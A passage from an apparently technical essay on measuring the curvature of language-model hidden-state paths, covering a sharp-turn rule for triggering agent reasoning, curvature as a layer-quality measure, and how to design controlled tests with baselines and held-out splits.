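| Trained classifier | 39.8 | 42.0 | 40.5 | 36.4 | 39.7 |

The headline result is a rise from 24.1 to 39.6 per cent. The 39.6 matches the average obtained by choosing the better of the two geometric rules in each column, and nobody could have made those choices in advance. Always reasoning gives 35.3 per cent, so most of the rise comes from reasoning at all. The sharp-turn rule adds about four points to that, while using fewer tokens.

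Even those four points may overstate the benefit, because the threshold for a sharp turn differed between the four settings and the study found good values by trying several. For the smaller model on the shop task, three thresholds gave 38.8, 39.7 and 36.3 per cent. In the same setting, a rule that used no path measure reached 39.3 per cent by triggering reasoning when a classifier predicted that the agent would look something up. The best action to use as a trigger was different for the airline task, so the sharp-turn rule may carry over better between tasks. Testing this would require fixing the threshold on one set of tasks and applying it to another, and comparing the rule with one that triggers reasoning equally often at random turns.

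### Curvature as a measure of layer quality

*Layer by Layer* uses curvature as one of several measures of how good a layer's states are for other tasks. Others include how varied the states are and how well they withstand small changes to the input. The aim is to identify useful layers, often in the middle of a model, without testing every layer on every task.

A correlation across layers is easy to obtain. A 24-layer model supplies only 24 points, and neighbouring layers are similar, so any quantity that dips in the middle will correlate strongly with any quantity that peaks there. Curvature therefore has to be compared with depth as a baseline. If always taking the middle layer works as well as taking the straightest one, measuring curvature doesn't help choose a layer. A researcher can test this by choosing the rule on some model families and applying it to others.

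### Designing a convincing test

Each of these uses needs its own comparison, since the cheapest rival explanation differs.

| What curvature should predict | Keep together when dividing the data | Match or control for | Simple predictor to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence ending | Each story | Punctuation, tokens per word | The model's probability of a full stop |
| Reading time | Each story or test sentence | Length, frequency and class of this word and the previous one | Surprisal and entropy |
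| Failure of a run | Each problem | Tokens or turns so far, type of action | Entropy, or a probe on the same states |
| Quality of a layer | Each model family | Number of layers | Relative depth |

The second column matters because readings of the same sentence, or runs on the same problem, aren't independent. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a predictor can score well by identifying the sentence or problem. The number of independent items also limits how small an effect a study can detect. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 four times out of five, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, takes about 3,100 independent words, and having more people read the same 144 words doesn't add to the number of independent words.

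A researcher studying failed runs could measure every path over tokens 1 to 500, using only runs that last at least that long, so that all the paths have the same length and none includes the ending. The baseline would contain the average entropy over those tokens, the mix of token types and the problem's length. A probe should receive the same states that the curvature calculation uses, because a turn involves three states and a probe given only one can't detect it. The researcher would use the training problems to choose the layer, the spacing of the states and any threshold, then add curvature to the baseline and report the change in accuracy on the test problems.

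Another control tests whether curvature predicts failure only because it reflects which tokens the text contains. The researcher replaces each state with one from another text, matched for token, position and vector length, and recalculates the curvature. If the new curvature predicts failure just as well, the choice of tokens explains the prediction. If only the original curvature predicts failure, the researcher next shuffles the original states within the 500 tokens and recalculates the curvature to test whether their order matters.
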